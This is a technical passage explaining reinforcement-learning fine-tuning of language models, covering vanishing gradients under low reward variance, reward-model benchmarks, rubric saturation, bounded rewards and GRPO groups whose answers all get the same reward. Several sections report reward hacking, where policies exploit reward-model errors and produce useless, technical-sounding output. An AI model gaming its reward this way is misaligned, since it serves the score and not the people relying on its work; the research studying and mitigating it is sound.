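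Supervised training avoids this problem because it raises the correct answer's probability whether or not the policy samples that answer. Its loss is −log π(correct answer), and each step pushes that answer's logit up by 1 − p, where p is the answer's current probability. With a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the rest, the average policy-gradient push is p(1 − p), so at p = 0.0001 the supervised push is 10,000 times as large.

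Razin and colleagues compared training times for a linear classifier with rewards of +1 and −1. To make the correct label the most likely one, policy gradients need time of at least order 1/s², where s is the standard deviation of the reward at the start of training. Supervised training needs at most order ln(1/s). If the correct label starts with a probability of one in a million instead of one in ten thousand, the policy-gradient bound rises a hundredfold, while the supervised bound rises only by a fixed amount.

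### The 2023 experiments

Razin and colleagues looked for the effect in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts with low rewards that barely varied. In NarrativeQA, which asks questions about passages of text, and ToTTo, which asks for descriptions of tables, the models often just continued the input text, so their answers all scored about equally badly.

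Reinforcement learning had little effect on most of these prompts. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and the later change in its average reward was 0.48 with PPO, but only 0.05 with supervised training. PPO with default settings reached a training reward of 0.10 on NarrativeQA, and the usual remedies of a higher learning rate, a higher sampling temperature or an added entropy bonus all lowered it. Supervised training followed by PPO reached 0.54.

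These results could reflect poor exploration, because a model that never samples a good answer cannot learn from it. Further experiments tested this using classification tasks with so few labels that the expected gradient could be computed exactly. Each network was first trained to spread its probability over several labels per example, then rewarded for a label outside that set on some of the examples. Even with exact gradients, policy-gradient training failed to learn those examples in a reasonable time, whereas supervised training learned them quickly.

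A short supervised warm-up was enough to restore the spread in rewards. On NarrativeQA, after a warm-up with 1% of the labelled inputs and 40% of the usual supervised steps, PPO reached 96% of the reward it reached after full supervised training. The models are now far out of date, but the finding helps explain why recipes such as InstructGPT's begin with supervised training.

### Accurate reward models that train slowly

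*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to reward models trained on human preferences, which the 2023 experiments did not use. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the right order. Accuracy does not measure how far apart the two scores are, but the policy gradient depends on that gap.

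Suppose a policy gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their true qualities are 0, 0.5 and 1. One reward model ranks them correctly but scores them 0.49, 0.50 and 0.51. Another scores them 0.1, 0 and 1, which reverses the order of A and B. With the ordinary policy gradient and a small step, the second model initially raises the policy's average true quality about 30 times as fast, despite its ranking error, because it scores C, the best answer, far above the other two.

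The 2025 theorem concerns the time the policy needs to raise its expected reward by a fixed amount. This time grows at least in proportion to

(average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises the minimum time tenfold. The limit applies to both the reward model's score and true quality. The 2023 theorem was not enough to prove this, since a gradient that starts small might grow quickly. The new proof shows that the higher derivatives of the objective are also small, so the policy cannot leave the flat region quickly. It assumes exact gradients and very small steps.

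In the other direction, *MMR1* (2025), a paper on multimodal reasoning, proves that the expected improvement from REINFORCE has a lower bound proportional to the prompt's reward variance. So although low variance makes training slow, high variance guarantees some progress on the reward being trained.

Razin and colleagues also prove that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow and an almost completely inaccurate one that makes it fast. Training with the inaccurate model is fast because it scores one good answer much higher than all the others. The proof applies to policies in which each answer has its own independent logit. At almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly, so the theorem does not imply that accuracy is harmful.

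To test this on language models, they trained Pythia-2.8B on prompts from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. They used ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, in place of human judgement as the "true" reward. They then trained five weaker reward models on ArmoRM's preferences, varying the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy itself instead of from UltraFeedback. They also made a compressed copy of the true reward, which kept the ranking of the answers but moved their scores closer together. The table shows the variance of each reward for the initial policy, after they put all the reward models on a common scale.

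| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, compressed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

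The compressed reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which was built to be accurate but improve the policy slowly, so the negative correlation for accuracy may not hold in general.

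The reward model's accuracy mattered more later in training. With an imperfect reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell because the policy exploited the model's errors (*reward hacking*). Policies trained with more accurate reward models typically reached a given true reward with less drift from the initial policy.

Reward variance depends on both the reward model and the policy, because the policy determines which answers are scored. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several Pythia and Llama 3.2 models with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every policy, and the reward it assigned rose the most during training. But it was inaccurate, and the gain did not carry over to the true reward.

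Multiplying all the scores by ten would raise their variance a hundredfold, but the noise in the sampled gradient would grow along with the signal. In preliminary trials, this rescaling did not change the trends.

### What reward-model benchmarks miss

Accuracy benchmarks predict a reward model's usefulness better for best-of-N sampling than for RLHF. In best-of-N sampling, a program generates N answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that scores on its accuracy benchmark strongly predict best-of-N performance, but that RLHF performance also depends on whether the policy and the reward model come from the same family of models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) found that scores on the original RewardBench, typically above 90, do not always predict the quality of RLHF.

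Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, report a more extreme mismatch. They compared nine ways of rewarding Alibaba's Qwen3-8B during training. A conventional reward model, Skywork-RM-V2, scored 86.4 on RewardBench 2, where the next-best score was 56.1. Yet the policy trained with it averaged 63.5 on eight tasks, the lowest of the nine, while the best policy averaged 73.0. Low reward variance could explain this result, but so could reward hacking.

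### Three causes of saturation

Reward saturation in RLHF can come about in three ways.

If all the policy's answers to a prompt are already about as good as they can be, the small gradient is harmless because there is little left to learn.

The reward model may give similar rewards to the policy's answers even when they differ in quality. In the Pythia experiment, the reward model trained on no answers from the policy ranked 76% of UltraFeedback's pairs correctly, but only 59% of pairs of the policy's own answers. Its rewards also had the lowest variance of the five trained models.

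Finally, the developer may have passed the reward model's scores through a function with a flat part, which turns different scores into nearly equal rewards.

The curves of average reward and reward variance can look the same in all three cases. Logging the scores before any transformation shows whether a flat function is causing the nearly constant rewards. Distinguishing the other two cases requires having people or a different judge evaluate the same answers. Checking how similar the answers are also helps, since a policy that repeats one answer gets equal rewards under any scoring method.

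### Evidence from rubric scores

Work from 2026 on rubrics offers the clearest evidence about these causes. A *rubric* is a list of criteria for answers to a prompt. For example, one criterion might be that a medical answer should mention when to see a doctor. A judge model marks each answer against the list, and the marks add up to a reward. Developers use rubrics for open-ended tasks where no program can check the answers.

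*RuACT* (2026) counted how often individual criteria distinguished between answers while Qwen3-4B trained on medical questions. Across about 123,000 pairs of a question and a criterion, with eight answers to each question, all eight answers passed the criterion in 36% of cases and all eight failed in 25%. In the other 39%, some passed and others failed. When all the answers to a question get the same mark on a criterion, that criterion adds the same amount to every reward, so it cancels out of the advantage whatever its weight. The total reward can still vary if the answers get different marks on other criteria.

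Chen and colleagues measured the total score instead. In about a quarter of their groups of eight, all eight answers received the same score. Every answer scored at least 0.8 out of 1 in 95.5% of these tied groups, and 0.2 or less in only 2.2%. The average spread of scores within a group also shrank during training, from 0.073 to 0.064.

A high training reward does not prove that the answers are good. *MetaRubric* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on health questions with a small judge model, then had three stronger models mark the answers. The training reward rose, but by the stronger models' marks the answers satisfied a smaller share of the rubric. Part of the reward was credit for content that the answers had left out.

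*RuACT* tested more directly whether saturated criteria hide real differences. A separate judge scored the same answers on a scale from 0 to 1, without seeing the original marks. Its scores varied on 71% of the criteria that every answer had passed, compared with 29% of those that every answer had failed. Part of the 71% may be noise, because the judge was a language model and any difference in scores counted as variation. Still, the gap suggests that many of the saturated criteria were too coarse to distinguish between the policy's answers.

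Splitting the saturated criteria into finer ones restored some of the signal. On fresh answers, a measure of contrast rose from 0.053 to 0.365. The reward's agreement with an independent judge rose from 57.7% to 60.8%. A shuffled version of the finer criteria lowered agreement to 53.6%, so added variance is useful only if it reflects quality.

The criteria that every answer had failed needed a different remedy. The untrained model could produce the required behaviour but almost never did so unprompted. When the prompt stated the missing requirement, the model's success rate on a sample of these criteria rose from 1% to 91%.

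Chen and colleagues try to separate the causes of low reward spread automatically. If the answers in a low-spread group have similar wording and meaning, their method skips the group. If the answers differ, it attributes the low spread to the rubric and uses the group to train a better rubric generator. Removing this filter and updating the policy on all groups lowered its average score from 73.0 to 70.8. However, the method can wrongly attribute a tie to the rubric, because different answers can be equally good.

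A rubric that distinguishes between outputs at the start of training may stop doing so later. *RARE* (2026), which trains models to write scripts, tracked when all eight scripts first got full marks on each original criterion. Criteria reached this point throughout training, and faster towards the end. At three checkpoints, *RARE* split the training run into two branches, one with the old rubric and one with a revised rubric. After 20 more steps, the revised rubric had produced better scripts in all three cases.

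Differences between answers can also disappear when their marks are added up. If one answer passes only the first of two equally weighted criteria and another passes only the second, their rewards are equal. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed marks with a statistical model, borrowed from exam analysis, that accounts for how strongly each criterion separates the current answers. The method scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary GRPO. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) measured the loss from averaging and found that the variance within a group was 0.10 for the combined score, compared with 0.18 for completeness alone.

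### Bounded rewards as a defence against reward hacking

Some developers flatten the reward on purpose. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, argue that a reward should have an upper limit, rise quickly at first and then level off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), uses the sigmoid function:

reward = σ(score − reference score), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x))

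The reward is σ(x), where σ is the sigmoid function and x is the reward model's score for the new answer minus its score for an answer from the model before reinforcement learning. Under the standard model of preferences, this reward is the probability that a labeller would prefer the new answer to the old one. A small change in score changes the reward by about that amount times the slope of the sigmoid, σ(x)(1 − σ(x)).

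| Score above the reference | Reward | Slope | Reward for one more point of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | +0.231 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 | +0.072 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0066 | +0.0042 |

The same small spread in scores gives a standard deviation of reward about 38 times smaller at a score of 5 than at 0, and a variance about 1,400 times smaller. The vanishing-gradient theorem implies that training on that prompt nearly stops.

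Fu and colleagues see this as an advantage, because high scores are the least reliable. In their experiments, the preference probability implied by the reward model tracked an outside judge's verdicts up to about 0.8, or a score of about 1.4 above the reference. Beyond that, the relationship weakened.

Google's Gemma2-2B was trained with PPO for one epoch on UltraFeedback data and compared with the same model before reinforcement learning. The table shows how often the judge, DeepSeek-V3, preferred the trained model's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions, after a correction for answer length.

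| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its mean | 0.0% |
| Logarithm of a sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Score from an average of five reward models (WARM) | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid of the centred score (PAR) | 70.8% |

Training on the raw score kept raising the reward while the answers became useless. When asked for slides about chip design in aerospace, one policy trained on the raw score produced a meaningless string of technical-sounding words. Capping the raw score or strengthening the KL penalty also reduced the damage, but clipping failed completely, so limiting the reward is not always enough. In a second epoch, the win rates for WARM and for the rescaled score declined, while PAR's stayed high.

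Fu and colleagues explain the benefit partly through PPO's value function, which predicts very large rewards poorly and then produces erratic advantages. They prove that bounded rewards limit the variance of the total reward the value function has to predict. But with their discount factor of 0.999, that limit is one million, so the theorem is weak evidence about the actual runs. The value function's measured loss, which was more stable with PAR, is better evidence.

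Their results are consistent with those on reward variance. High variance makes the policy follow the reward model faster, which helps while the scores reflect quality but does harm once they no longer do. PAR is steep near the reference, where the scores are more reliable, and flattens where they are less reliable. However, the sigmoid gives nearly the same reward to an excellent answer as to one that exploits the reward model, so it slows learning from both. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. Its main benefit is to keep the policy good for longer, so that developers can stop when the reward levels off instead of having to stop at a brief peak.

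The benefit also depends on the model and the algorithm. With PPO on a dataset of helpful conversations, training on the raw score eventually reduced the win rate of the larger Gemma2-9B to zero, while PAR remained stable. Qwen3-4B-Base did not collapse with either reward. With GRPO, which has no value function, PAR made less difference. It reduced the late decline of Llama 3.1 8B, whose win rate ended near 0.62 instead of 0.52, but on Qwen3-4B-Base the raw score gave a slightly higher final win rate, 0.84 compared with 0.81. Fu and colleagues attribute the smaller effect to the missing value function. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation probably contributes, since it undoes much of the sigmoid's flattening.

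## Groups in which every answer gets the same reward

In a *unanimous group*, all the answers earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can enlarge a small difference between rewards, but it cannot create one. A *split group* contains both right and wrong answers.

### The update from k right answers

Suppose that k of the G answers in a group are right and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean reward is k/G and the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

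advantage of a right answer = √((G − k)/k)

advantage of a wrong answer = −√(k/(G − k))

GRPO multiplies each answer's advantage by the gradient of its log-probability and averages the results over the group. Let s₊ be the average gradient for the right answers and s₋ the average for the wrong ones. The right answers together contribute (k/G) · √((G − k)/k) · s₊, which simplifies to √(k(G − k))/G · s₊. The wrong answers contribute the same multiple of −s₋, so

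update = √(k(G − k))/G · (s₊ − s₋)

The difference s₊ − s₋ points towards the right answers and away from the wrong ones. The factor in front sets the scale. As Bay and Yearick point out, it equals the standard deviation by which GRPO has just divided. If the algorithm skips the division, as the variant Dr. GRPO does, the factor becomes k(G − k)/G². Both formulas describe the first step after sampling, when clipping has no effect, and both leave out the KL penalty. For groups of eight they give these values:

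| Right answers | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Scale of the update | Scale without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 8 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

Between four right answers and one, GRPO's scale falls by only a third. Between one and none, it falls to zero.

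### The chance of a unanimous group

If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, all G answers are right with probability p^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)^G. The chance of a unanimous group is therefore

p^G + (1 − p)^G

| Chance that an answer is right | G = 4 | G = 8 | G = 16 | G = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | 0.003% | about 0 |
| 0.25 or 0.75 | 32% | 10% | 1% | about 0 |
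| 0.1 or 0.9 | 66% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

Policies with the same average accuracy can have very different shares of unanimous groups. If a policy solves half the prompts 99% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, its average accuracy is 50% and 92% of its groups of eight are unanimous. If it solves every prompt half the time, its average accuracy is still 50%, but only 0.8% of its groups are unanimous.

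### All right, all wrong and all unsafe

In GRPO, subtracting the mean turns a group of eight rewards of 1 or eight rewards of 0 into eight zeros, so the reward-driven update is zero in both cases. A developer can tell the two cases apart by the average reward in the training log.

This matters much more for the all-wrong groups. When the policy always solves a prompt, there is little to correct. If later training makes it fail occasionally, some of the prompt's groups will again contain both right and wrong answers, and a lone failure among eight gets an advantage of −2.65. GRPO can then correct the policy, as long as the prompt stays in the training set. When the policy always fails a prompt, GRPO can't learn from that prompt's groups until a right answer turns up, either by chance or because training on other prompts has made one more likely.

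The same problem arises in safety training. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) note that a model may answer many difficult prompts unsafely every time, which leaves no contrast between safe and unsafe behaviour to learn from. Their reward runs from 0 for complete help with a harmful request to 1 for a refusal. If all eight answers to a request for help with a crime comply fully, GRPO's reward-driven update is the same as if all eight had refused, so a policy can be too consistently unsafe for GRPO to correct.

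### How common unanimous groups are

Bay and Yearick used published results for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B to estimate how often unanimous groups occur on a realistic mix of problems. The model had attempted each of the 215,608 mathematics problems in Big-Math 64 times. By the formula, 59% of groups would be unanimous at a group size of 4, 44% at 8, 32% at 16 and 17% at 64. The model solved 7.2% of the problems on every attempt and 4.0% on none, and Bay and Yearick count these 11.2% as unanimous at any group size. That probably overstates how often groups are unanimous, since a model with a 1% chance of solving a problem fails all 64 attempts more than half the time.

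Groups in which every answer gets the same reward tend to become more common during training. *EP-GRPO* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a GRPO run on the MATH dataset with groups of eight. Of 16,882 recorded steps, 59% had groups with no reward variance. The share was 54% early in the run, 61% in the middle and 62% at the end.

These groups become more common partly because the model learns to answer the training prompts correctly. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Explore Data Left Behind in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained three sizes of Qwen2.5 with DAPO and counted the training prompts on which every sampled answer was right. Before training there were none. Afterwards the share was 8.7% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 21.3% for 7 billion and 74.8% for 32 billion. On a fixed set of prompts, a stronger model runs out of groups with differing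 rewards sooner.

With smaller groups or a weaker policy, most groups with equal rewards contain only wrong answers. In *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) logged 800 groups of four answers while training Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In one run, 55% of the groups were all wrong and 14% were all correct. If the policy had had the same 25% chance of solving each problem, roughly its starting accuracy, only 32% of the groups would have been all wrong or all correct.

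Unanimous groups waste the compute spent generating them and shrink the effective batch. If a batch contains 64 prompts and 59% of the groups are unanimous, only about 26 prompts contribute to the reward-driven update. Adam can restore the size of the averaged gradient, but its direction is noisier when estimated from 26 prompts than from 64.

It is harder to establish whether this limits final performance. In *Train Less, Learn More*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) compared a plain and a stronger version of GRPO at several checkpoints. They recorded each version's share of prompts with no right answer and its test score as a fraction of the better version's score at that checkpoint. The two measures had a correlation of −0.86. But a weaker model produces both more all-wrong groups and lower test scores, so a strong negative correlation would appear even if those groups did no harm.

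Experiments that vary the group size give somewhat better evidence. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 16.2% on five mathematics benchmarks before training. When Zhang and colleagues trained it with 16, 8, 4 and 2 answers per prompt, its average rose to 34.0%, 32.1%, 31.3% and 28.2%, respectively. Groups of two thus produced about two-thirds of the gain that groups of 16 did. The runs with smaller groups also used fewer answers in total, so groups with identical rewards explain at most part of their lower accuracy.

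### When one answer differs

A right answer gets an advantage of 2.65 when it is the only one in a group of eight, and 1 when half the group's answers are right. GRPO gives rare successes this extra weight, which can speed up learning on hard prompts. Bay and Yearick simulated this with 6,000 prompts, each represented by a single parameter that set the chance of a right answer. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the average success rate on the hardest quarter of prompts had reached 99% with GRPO and 88% without dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

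In the simulation, a right answer was always worth reinforcing, but a language model can also be right by luck. On a question with four options, random guessing gets two answers in eight right on average, and about 90% of groups of eight contain both right and wrong answers. GRPO then makes updates of ordinary size even though none of the answers involved reasoning. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, call this part of the signal the spurious advantage. They found that 56% of the problems in the MATH training set have answers from a limited range, such as small whole numbers, and that always answering "2" solves 2.7% of the set. Most of these ranges contain many more than four possible answers, so guessing is a greater danger with multiple-choice questions.

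Their alternative gives every right answer an advantage of 1 and every wrong answer −k/(G − k), so the advantages in a group still sum to zero. This is equivalent to multiplying GRPO's update by √(k/(G − k)), which makes its scale k/G. The scale is then 0.125 for a group with one success in eight and 0.875 for a group with seven. The method therefore reduces the influence of lucky guesses by reducing the influence of all hard prompts.

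Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on MATH with groups of 16. Their method averaged 36.6% over eight benchmarks, compared with 34.2% for GRPO. Accuracy rose from 29.5% to 35.4% on AQuA, a multiple-choice test, but fell from 56.6% to 53.6% on MATH-500, a free-answer test. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the average gain was one point. The larger gain on multiple-choice questions fits the explanation based on luck, although a rule that favours easier prompts might suit a very small model for other reasons.

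When only one answer in a group fails, the failure may be a checker error. Suppose all eight answers are right but the checker rejects one because of its formatting. That answer gets an advantage of −2.65, so a group that would have produced no update now pushes the model away from a right answer. If the checker wrongly rejects 1% of right answers, this happens in about 8% of groups with eight right answers.

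### How the division magnifies small score differences

With continuous scores, GRPO can assign large advantages even when the answers don't differ in any way that matters. Suppose a reward model gives seven answers a score of 0.800 and the eighth 0.801. The standard deviation is 0.00033, so the eighth answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and the others get −0.38. One right answer and seven wrong ones would get the same advantages, so GRPO avoids the slowdown that the vanishing-gradient theorem predicts.

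The small constant that implementations add to the denominator offers little protection. If the constant is 0.0001, the advantage in this example falls only from 2.65 to 2.03. With the same constant, the advantage falls to 0.08 if the gap between the scores is 0.00001 instead of 0.001. The constant therefore suppresses differences much smaller than itself but leaves larger ones nearly intact, even if they are only noise, in which case GRPO is in effect training on a random reward.

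*Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) describes the division as unstable when a group's rewards barely vary, and adds that removing it does not help when the rewards are identical. In the example, removing it would reduce the eighth answer's advantage to 0.0009. That avoids the magnification, but if the score difference reflects a real difference in quality, the policy would hardly learn from it.

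### Drawing more answers

When all eight answers in a group get the same reward, the rewards provide no basis for preferring one answer to another. Fixing this requires either collecting more rewards or adding an assumption about how to use the existing ones.

The most direct way to collect more is *dynamic sampling*, which DAPO uses. The algorithm discards unanimous groups and samples replacements until it has enough split groups for the update. (Developers also filter out groups with little reward variance to prevent template collapse.) The replacements can come from the same prompt or from different ones. Sampling the same prompt again provides new evidence about its answers, but the cost depends heavily on p. With groups of eight, the average number of groups needed to get a split one is 1/(1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸):

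- at p = 0.5, about 1.01 groups, or 8 answers;
- at p = 0.1, about 1.8 groups, or 14 answers;
- at p = 0.01, about 13 groups, or 104 answers.

If p is zero, the search never succeeds, so implementations limit it. Replacing the prompt avoids the long search but leaves the original prompt unsolved.

Repeated sampling also gives hard prompts more influence on the policy. When the policy answers a prompt correctly only 1% of the time (p = 0.01), about 97% of the split groups contain exactly one right answer. Once the algorithm finds such a group, the update from it has a scale of 0.33, two-thirds of the maximum. This is useful if the success was genuine, but it also gives lucky answers more influence.

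In Bay and Yearick's simulation, dynamic sampling learned fastest per update, but it had to generate 3.5 times as many answers as it used. Each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so progress on one prompt could not help with another, whereas in a language model it can. In comparisons on language models, the benefit was small. With the same number of answers generated per prompt, Zhang and colleagues measured average accuracies of 34.1% for DAPO and 34.0% for GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 47.5% and 46.9% with a 7-billion-parameter one. DAPO combines dynamic sampling with a looser upper clipping limit, so even these differences may not come from dynamic sampling.

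Zhang and colleagues' own method, AERO, starts with eight answers per prompt. If all are wrong, it draws two more at a time until one is right or the budget runs out. The share of prompts with only wrong answers was 26% under AERO and 34% under GRPO for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and 18% and 24% for the 7-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points for the smaller model and 1.1 for the larger one, but the smaller model's gain was well within the range of chance. The improvement in speed was clearer, with each training step taking about half as long. AERO generated as many answers as GRPO but saved time by using fewer of them in the update, an average of 4.6 per prompt instead of 16.

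Using larger groups also adds evidence, but prompts with success rates near 0 or 100% need more answers. Bay and Yearick calculated how many answers a prompt needs for the average GRPO update to reach 95% of its value in a very large group. A prompt that the policy solves half the time needs 11, and one that it solves 5% of the time needs 69. At that lower success rate, a group of eight gives only 54% of the large-group value. A single group size for all prompts therefore produces more answers than necessary for prompts of middling difficulty or too few for the hardest ones.

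### Choosing prompts that will split

A trainer can try to avoid generating groups whose answers all get the same reward, instead of discarding them afterward. One common method skips prompts that have recently proved too easy or too hard. Ellison and colleagues argue that a prompt's current success rate is a poor guide, because the prompt's usefulness depends on whether its groups will get mixed rewards later in training.

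If a prompt's success rate rises from 5% to 20%, the chance that all eight answers in a group get the same reward falls from 66% to 17%. If another prompt's success rate rises from 55% to 92%, the gain in accuracy is larger, but that chance rises from 1% to 51%.

To predict such changes, Ellison and colleagues first train a copy of the model on 512 prompts for a few epochs. They then have the original model and the trained copy each answer every prompt in the full set four times. A prompt gets a high score if all-wrong groups have become less likely and split groups are now likely. The main run samples high-scoring prompts more often, but draws a quarter of its prompts evenly from the whole set. The preparation requires 14.7% as many answers as the main run.

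The table shows accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and the share of generated groups that were split, averaged over three runs with each of two Qwen3 models.

| Method | Accuracy, 1.7B | Split groups, 1.7B | Accuracy, 4B | Split groups, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with even sampling | 37.7% | 46% | 48.1% | 53% |
| Dynamic sampling | 38.5% | 47% | 48.7% | 55% |
| Skipping prompts judged uninformative | 38.2% | 53% | 48.6% | 60% |
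| Prediction from the short run | 39.5% | 61% | 49.7% | 67% |
| Prediction and dynamic sampling | 40.1% | 63% | 50.2% | 69% |

Prediction more than doubled the gain from dynamic sampling. With the smaller model, training with prediction matched ordinary GRPO's best accuracy after 68.5% of the main run, so it needed only about 83% as many answers, even counting the preparation. The prediction applies only to one combination of model, group size and reward, so a developer who changes any of them would have to check it again.

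In *Prompt Replay*, Baroian and Berger (2026) tried a method that needs no preparation. It stores prompts that the model answered correctly between 25% and 75% of the time, and later samples new answers to them, starting with the prompts whose success rate was closest to 50%. Up to 75% of each batch came from this store, and each prompt could be reused up to 15 times.

In three comparisons using Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, replay reduced the number of all-wrong groups and at first raised accuracy faster than the ordinary method did, but its accuracy levelled off early. In the two comparisons where the ordinary method ran for longer, its final accuracy was about two points higher. Baroian and Berger suspect that their settings repeated the same prompts too often and caused overfitting, but they did not test this. They ran each configuration only once.

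Selecting prompts increases the share of the budget that produces comparisons between answers with different rewards, but adds no evidence about answers to the prompts it avoids. If the policy needs to learn something that appears only in those prompts, selection can delay or prevent that learning.

### Making the answers differ

Another approach keeps unanimous prompts but changes how the policy samples answers to them. Liu, Liang and colleagues raise the sampling *temperature*, which divides the logits before the softmax. A temperature of 1 leaves the policy's probabilities unchanged, and a higher one makes them more even. After DAPO training, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.2 cut the share of prompts whose sampled answers were all correct from 74.8% to 34.8% for the 32-billion-parameter model and from 21.3% to 5.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

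Their method, ERPO, raises a prompt's temperature by a small step each time all its answers are right. It improved on DAPO, raising average accuracy across four mathematics benchmarks from 30.7% to 31.9% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 41.8% to 42.8% for the 7-billion-parameter one. The checker marks the new answers like any others, so the method supplies real evidence. However, the extra mistakes may be slips that the policy would rarely make at its normal temperature. The answers also no longer come from the policy's own distribution, so without a correction the updates have the bias described earlier for answers from an older policy. The method does nothing for prompts whose answers are all wrong.

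If a trainer breaks a problem into steps and checks each one, two failed attempts at the problem can get different rewards. In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) prepare a chain of sub-questions for each training problem, with answers that only the checker uses. If fewer than half of a group's answers are right, the policy tries again with the sub-questions in the prompt. Half the reward depends on the share of sub-questions it answers correctly before its first mistake, and the other half on getting the whole chain and the final answer right. With three sub-questions, an attempt that gets only the first right earns 1/6, and one that gets only the first two right earns 1/3.

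On 2,400 problems, this method raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks to 65.9%, compared with 55.8% for ordinary GRPO. The gain is much larger than those from resampling, but the method also uses much more outside information, since it must be given the sub-questions and their answers. It also applies to split groups with few right answers, so the result does not measure the benefit for all-wrong groups alone.

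Latif and colleagues use a similar idea for safety. During training, they add a system prompt telling the model to refuse harmful requests, so that it produces safe answers where it would otherwise produce none. They remove the prompt for testing because users of an open model may not include it. Their main method does not use policy gradients, but they also used the prompt in a GRPO comparison. In both cases, the safe answers give the model new information to learn from, but the behaviour has to carry over to requests without the prompt.

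### Giving a unanimous group an advantage anyway

Some methods change only the advantages, not the answers or rewards. One such method, which Liu, Liang and colleagues tested in addition to ERPO, adds a fictitious wrong answer when computing the mean and standard deviation of a group whose answers are all correct. With 16 real answers, each then gets an advantage of +0.25. This raised the smaller model's average accuracy from 30.7% to 32.1%, slightly more than ERPO did, but left the 7-billion-parameter model at 41.7%, compared with 41.8% for DAPO. Because the rule reinforces all 16 answers equally, it can consolidate what the policy already does but can't show which answer is better.

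AERO does something similar for any prompts whose answers still all get the same reward. It replaces the group's success rate, k/G, with (k + 1)/(G + 2), the estimate you get by assuming beforehand that all success rates are equally likely. After eight failures in eight attempts, the estimate is 0.1 instead of 0, so every wrong answer falls below it and gets a negative advantage. Adding this rule to ordinary GRPO made the gradients about 1.5 times as large but raised average accuracy only from 31.8% to 32.2%. The extra gradient comes from the prior assumption about success rates and contains no information about which of the eight wrong answers was closest to correct.

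Other methods assign different advantages to different tokens. Yu and colleagues explain in their survey of remedies that RL-ZVP, from the paper *No Prompt Left Behind* (2026), derives nonzero advantages from the policy's entropy at each token.

An experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that high-entropy tokens matter more to the result, so entropy might be a sensible guide. They took 2,460 problems that a trained model had solved and replaced 5% of the tokens in each solution at random. Replacing the highest-entropy tokens reduced accuracy more than 3.5 times as much as replacing the lowest-entropy ones. But entropy does not show whether the choice at such a token was good or bad, so it supplies a prior about where to concentrate an update and no new evidence about the answer.

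### Fixed advantages of +1 and −1

Nie and colleagues drop the group comparison and give every right answer an advantage of +1 and every wrong answer −1. Training can then use whether a unanimous group was right or wrong, which GRPO already records but loses when it subtracts the mean. The method still does not rank the answers within such a group.

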